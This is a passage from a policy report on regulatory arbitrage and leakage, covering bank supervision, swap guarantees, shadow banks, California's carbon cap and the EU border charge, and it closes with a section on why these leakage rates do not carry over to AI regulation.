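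Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, found a similar pattern in 916 cross-border takeovers announced between 1995 and 2012. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than the target bank's country. They may have been looking for lighter regulation, but strict rules may also produce sounder banks that can afford to buy others.

### Softer supervisors and lenders outside the bank rules

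Two banks can face the same rules but different supervisors. Federal and state officials take turns examining many US banks with state charters, on a schedule set by law. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, in *Inconsistent Regulators*, which appeared in its final form in 2014, used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same bank. The data covered 1996 to 2010 and banks with less than $10 billion in assets, excluding those with the two worst ratings, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

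Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The comparison is unusually free of selection bias because a bank cannot choose who examines it next, but for the same reason it provides no evidence of migration. It does show that an equivalence clause can leave a real difference in safety if a more lenient supervisor enforces the equivalent rule.

Agarwal and colleagues found more bank failures in states with more lenient supervisors, which suggests that the federal downgrades were often justified. But those states may also have had weaker economies, so the failures don't prove that the tougher federal ratings were more accurate.

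Mortgage lending moved to companies outside the bank rules. Shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits and so escape most bank regulation, nearly doubled their share of new US home loans between 2007 and 2015. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of better technology. They compared places where four increases in the regulatory burden, such as higher capital requirements, had affected banks to different degrees. Banks cut back more where the rules constrained them more, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Using a model of the whole market, the researchers attributed about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology.

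The 60% is the share of shadow banks' growth attributed to the rules, so it differs from a leakage rate, which is the share of banks' lost lending that shadow banks replaced. Suppose shadow banks make 100 more loans, 60 of them because of the rules. If the rules led banks to make 80 fewer loans, the leakage rate is 0.75, and if they led banks to make 300 fewer, it is 0.2. Since shadow banks filled only part of the gap, the rate in the affected markets was probably between zero and one.

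The 60% also depends on the model. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reports that a draft from May 2017 attributed up to 55% of the growth to regulation and 35% to technology. It also notes that online lenders rely almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that support much of the US mortgage market. The lenders' loans were outside the bank rules, but much of the risk could still fall on taxpayers, who had rescued both companies in 2008.

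### Swaps without guarantees

The best-documented case in finance involves interest rate swaps and the foreign affiliates of American banks. In such a swap, a bank takes over a customer's variable interest payments in return for fixed payments. After swaps and similar contracts worsened the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required banks to trade the most common kinds on open electronic platforms and to report their trades.

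The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most US swaps, said in its *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement* (2013) that these rules covered a foreign affiliate's swaps if a US company guaranteed them. At the time, American banks guaranteed almost all of their affiliates' swaps, so the test seemed to cover nearly all of them.

But a bank can remove a guarantee from a contract. AFR (2014), a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial rules, had warned in 2012 that this could become "a truly major loophole". Levinson (2015), in *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, a Reuters investigation, reports that banks used this loophole by relying on a footnote under which only explicit promises of support counted as guarantees. A derivatives lawyer estimated that the five largest banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014.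 Madigan, in *100% not guaranteed*, reported that one bank had removed the guarantees between its London affiliate and about 20 foreign dealers.

In January 2013, US banks traded more than $1 trillion a month in the market where dealers trade euro interest-rate swaps with one another. By August 2014, this had fallen to $125 billion. Some US swaps markets lost 95% of their volume in less than two years. Yet Levinson reports that American banks were trading as actively as ever. Trades by their London affiliates were now recorded in the statistics as trades by European banks.

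The banks' own papers link the trades to the rule, so this migration is documented. Bank of America told clients that it would book all swaps in euros and sterling through London from 25 November 2014. A banking lobby group gave its members talking points to use if regulators asked about the missing guarantees. If total trading did not fall, almost all of the $875 billion drop in the monthly euro figure reappeared in London, a leakage rate close to one. This is an inference from Levinson's description, because he does not give a count of the affiliates' trades.

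Even by bank executives' account, the rule caused the move. They said they had little choice because European trading platforms were turning US banks away to avoid the CFTC's rules, and foreign clients were threatening to use other banks.

The lobby group argued that removing guarantees made the US financial system safer, because an American parent would no longer owe its affiliate's debts. Even without a legal obligation, however, a bank might rescue a large affiliate to protect its reputation. Levinson found that the prices clients paid barely changed when they lost the guarantee, which suggests that many expected a rescue. But some clients may have had no bargaining power. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank.

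Regulators tried three other tests after the banks began removing guarantees.

| Test | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where staff work (November 2013) | Swaps that US-based staff arrange for a foreign affiliate | The CFTC repeatedly delayed enforcement and abandoned the test in 2020 |
| Consolidated accounts (proposed 2015, final 2016) | Affiliates whose results appear in a US parent's accounts | Applies only to collateral for swaps that do not go through a clearing house |
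| Significant risk subsidiary (2020) | Important affiliates of very large US groups | Exempts affiliates of bank groups that the Federal Reserve supervises |

Treasury & Risk's *Wall Street Bid on Cross-Border Swaps Quashed* (2013) reported that the first of these "effectively closes the loophole", which turned out to be too optimistic. The accounting test is harder to escape than the guarantee test, because a bank can easily delete a guarantee from a contract but would normally have to give up control of an affiliate to remove it from the group's accounts. *Double standards*, an article on the proposed version, pointed out that affiliates without guarantees would still escape the other swap rules.

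The CFTC adopted the 2020 test by three votes to two, according to *CFTC Finalizes New Cross-Border Swap Rules, But How Much Has Changed?* (2020) by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that had lobbied for the banks over the 2013 guidance. The test exempts groups under the Federal Reserve, so it misses most of the affiliates that had lost their guarantees. There is no good estimate of how much trading any of the three tests brought back under US rules.

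### Supervising the whole bank

The 2020 exemption relies on consolidated supervision, which became an international standard after the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed. BCCI had its holding company and one main bank in Luxembourg and another main bank in the Cayman Islands, but it ran much of its business from London. For years the two banks had different auditors. Each regulator saw part of the group, and none had clear responsibility for all of it, so BCCI could hide losses by moving them between its parts. Regulators in several countries shut it down on 5 July 1991, after auditors reported widespread fraud.

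In 1992 the Basel Committee, a forum of bank supervisors from leading economies, set minimum standards for international banks. Under them, a bank's home regulator should supervise the whole group, and both the home and the host country should approve a new foreign office. A host country can restrict or refuse a bank whose home supervision is inadequate. A 1991 US law generally requires foreign banks to show that they have such supervision before opening an office. The EU later required banks to keep their head office in the country that licensed them, so a bank could no longer hold a licence in Luxembourg and run its affairs from London.

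These standards made it harder to set up another bank like BCCI, but nobody has measured how much migration they prevented. Most major banking countries adopted them within a few years, which left no good comparison group. Houston and colleagues' data begin in 1996, four years after the standards, and still show money moving to countries with lighter rules. Consolidated supervision lets one regulator see the whole banking group, but it does not make every country's rules equally strict.

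A 2002 EU law gave companies a reason to look for a convenient lead supervisor, because it required foreign financial groups to have equivalent supervision at home. Large American investment banks had no supervisor covering the whole group, so in 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a voluntary programme for them. The SEC ended it in September 2008, after three of the five participating banks had failed or agreed to a sale, and the SEC's chairman said that voluntary regulation did not work. The insurer AIG also had a lead supervisor, a small agency that specialised in savings banks. Trades made by AIG's London office brought the company down that year, and taxpayers funded a $182 billion rescue.

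### Factories that moved output out of California

California began to cap greenhouse gas emissions in 2013. Companies need an allowance for each tonne they emit, and they can receive allowances free, buy them at auction or buy them from one another. The cap applies to power stations and factories that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year. Plants of that size anywhere in the country have had to report their emissions to the federal government since 2010.

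Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, used these reports for 2,806 plants belonging to 511 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They compared each company's Californian plants with its plants in other states. They also compared plants outside California whose owners had a Californian plant with those whose owners did not.

Companies short of funding cut emissions at their California plants by 28–33% relative to their plants elsewhere. Their plants in other states raised emissions by 18–29% relative to plants owned by companies with none in California. Companies with easy access to credit showed no significant change in either place.

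Bartram and colleagues attribute the difference to the companies' finances. A company that can borrow cheaply keeps every profitable plant running, even if the cap makes one less profitable, but a company short of money has to choose between plants. The cap cost each of these constrained companies roughly $20 million, equal to 4% of the average company's interest payments, which was enough to change which plants they favored. They moved production mainly to plants that did similar work and had spare capacity, and they moved more of it to states that were nearby or had weaker environmental rules. The cap did not noticeably reduce their Californian plants' emissions per dollar of sales.

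To check whether another cause had raised emissions outside California at the same time, Bartram and colleagues repeated the test as if Texas or Louisiana had introduced the cap. They found no such pattern. The final version of their paper, published in 2022, has the same main conclusion.

In the study, total emissions from companies short of finance rose by about 21%. If the cap caused the rise, their emissions must have increased more elsewhere than they fell in California, so their leakage rate was above one. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory releases it, so the cap would have increased the harm from these companies' emissions.

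An exact leakage rate is harder to calculate. On average, each of these companies emitted about 0.72 million tonnes a year in California and 4.6 million elsewhere. A 28% cut in the first figure is 0.2 million tonnes, and an 18% rise in the second is 0.8 million, so each tonne cut in California would add about four elsewhere. A company that is only moving production has no obvious reason to increase its emissions that much. The calculation is probably off because the study's percentages give every plant equal weight, while a few huge plants account for most of the tonnage. Half of these companies' Californian observations were below 58,000 tonnes, but the average was 430,000.

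The study also has only 119 yearly observations of the companies that matter most, those that were short of finance and had plants both inside and outside California. That is about 20 companies a year. The main results exclude electricity companies. The study is good evidence that the cap moved some production, but a poor basis for estimating the whole programme's leakage rate.

California tries to keep factories from leaving by giving them free allowances in proportion to what they produce. A cement maker that moves half its output to Nevada loses the allowances for that half. IEMAC's *2025 Annual Report of the Independent Emissions Market Advisory Committee* (2026), from the state's official advisers, calls this potentially very effective if the state sets the amount well. But the state could use the allowances for something else, and giving them away means other industries have to cut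 their emissions more. The companies in Bartram and colleagues' study moved production even though many received free allowances. The state now plans to evaluate its policies on leakage, according to CMTA's *CARB Adopts Major Updates to California's Cap-and-Invest Program*, from a manufacturers' association.

### Charging for carbon at the border

California treats electricity differently because it imports so much of it, about a third of what it used in 2016. A company that brings power into the state needs allowances for the emissions from producing it, just as a Californian power station does. In principle, this removes the advantage of generating power outside the state.

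The importer can avoid the charge by changing which power it buys. Suppose a utility in Oregon owns a dam and a coal plant, and sells California some of the output from each. After the charge begins, it sells California only power from the dam and serves its Oregon customers with the coal power. California records lower emissions, but the coal plant runs as before. Economists call this *resource shuffling*. California prohibits it but allows a list of exceptions.

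An importer can also leave the source unspecified. California then assumes 0.428 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which is typical of a gas plant, while a coal plant emits about one tonne. At $12 a tonne, an importer would owe about $12 for a megawatt-hour of coal power if it declared the source and about $5 if it didn't.

Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, estimated leakage in the power sector with the charge in place. They simulated the western electricity market and, separately, compared the usage of coal and gas plants in the western United States with that of similar plants in the eastern and Texas grids.

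| Year | Leakage rate in the simulation | Range from the plant comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 96% | 41–218% |
| 2016 | 83% | 17–177% |

The ranges are wide because western plants might have changed their output without the cap, for example after a dry year for hydropower. The programme could have kept most of its benefit in 2016, or it could have done more harm than good. Even the lowest figures are above zero, so the charge probably did not stop leakage, but the data cannot show how much worse leakage would have been without it. An earlier study by Fell and Maniloff, cited by Lo Prete and colleagues, put leakage at about 50% for a group of north-eastern states that capped power station emissions without charging for imports. The two regions have different power stations and connections to their neighbours, so the comparison does not show that California's charge failed. Lo Prete and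 colleagues suggest limiting the use of the assumed rate.

The EU has gone further by charging importers for the emissions from making certain goods. Since 1 January 2026, its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has applied to cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have to buy certificates for these emissions at a price linked to the EU's carbon market, and can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. The AI Act's rule on output "used in the Union" follows a similar principle.

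It is too early to say whether the border charge has reduced migration. Importers are due to start buying certificates for their 2026 imports only in February 2027. The EU is phasing the charge in until 2034 while it withdraws the free allowances that have protected its own industries. Studies of trade before 2026 mostly found little leakage from the EU's carbon market, perhaps because of those allowances. If so, the border charge may succeed by keeping leakage low as the allowances disappear, and it will be hard to tell whether the charge kept leakage low or had no effect.

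The ways around the charge are easier to predict. A foreign steelmaker with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send Europe the clean steel and sell the rest elsewhere, as the Oregon utility does with its power. A manufacturer can also ship finished machines instead of the steel inside them. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the charge to about 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, and strengthening checks against avoidance. Importers of up to 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year are exempt, so a large buyer might try to split its orders among several companies. The rule exempts about nine in ten importers but only about 1% of the emissions, so splitting orders will probably matter less than switching to finished goods.

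### Why these rates do not carry over to AI

Bartram and colleagues could study California's cap because plants in every state had reported their emissions for three years before it began. AI has no such record. The federal inventories leave out intelligence agencies and are likely to miss tools that contractors choose for themselves. Even a complete inventory would be hard to use, because AI tools can't be counted in a standard unit the way emissions can be counted in tonnes and loans in dollars. One entry might be a tool that a clerk uses once a month, and another might be a system that scans thousands of faces a day.

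How hard it is to move also differs. A factory needs spare capacity in another state, and a bank needs an affiliate that clients will accept. Leakage might be higher for AI, since an Austin police officer needed only a colleague in Leander and an email account, but it could also be lower, since a benefits agency cannot easily move its work into a classified system. Even within California's cap, companies short of money had a leakage rate above one, while richer companies had no measurable leakage. An average from banks or factories would therefore be a poor guess for police forces or spy agencies.

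Computing power is the easiest part of AI to count. The November 2026 chip rule measures it in standard units, and licence applications will give US officials a record of large rentals to Chinese companies. The record will not include smuggled chips or contracts below the threshold, and officials will have no comparable count of rentals from before the rule.
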